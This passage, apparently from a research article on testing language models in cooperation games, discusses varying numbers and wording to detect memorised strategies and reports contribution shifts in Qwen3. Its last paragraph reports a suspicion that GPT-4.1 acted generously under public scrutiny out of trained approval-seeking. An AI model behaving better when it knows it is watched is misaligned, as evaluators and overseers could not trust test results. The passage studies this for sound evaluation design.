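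Models may also recognise a familiar game. Changing the story helps to test for this, but changing the numbers is a stronger check. With generous partners, a selfish agent should stop contributing when three rounds remain if the multiplier is 1.2, but only in the last round if it is 3. An agent that has learned a fixed rule from textbooks will get some of these cases wrong.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the rules. When Huynh and colleagues removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen3's average contribution at low and high risk rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Replacing moral words with neutral ones made much less difference to most models, but stating the agent's goal had a large effect at zero risk. Researchers should therefore try several wordings in every version of the game, with and without a stated goal.

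The hardest problem to remove is the model's awareness that it is being tested. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 was generous under public scrutiny because its training had taught it to seek approval. Using the same story and layout in all three versions would help, because a model that behaves well for an audience would then have similar reasons to do so in each. The difference between versions could still be informative even if none of the contribution rates matched the model's behavior in real work.
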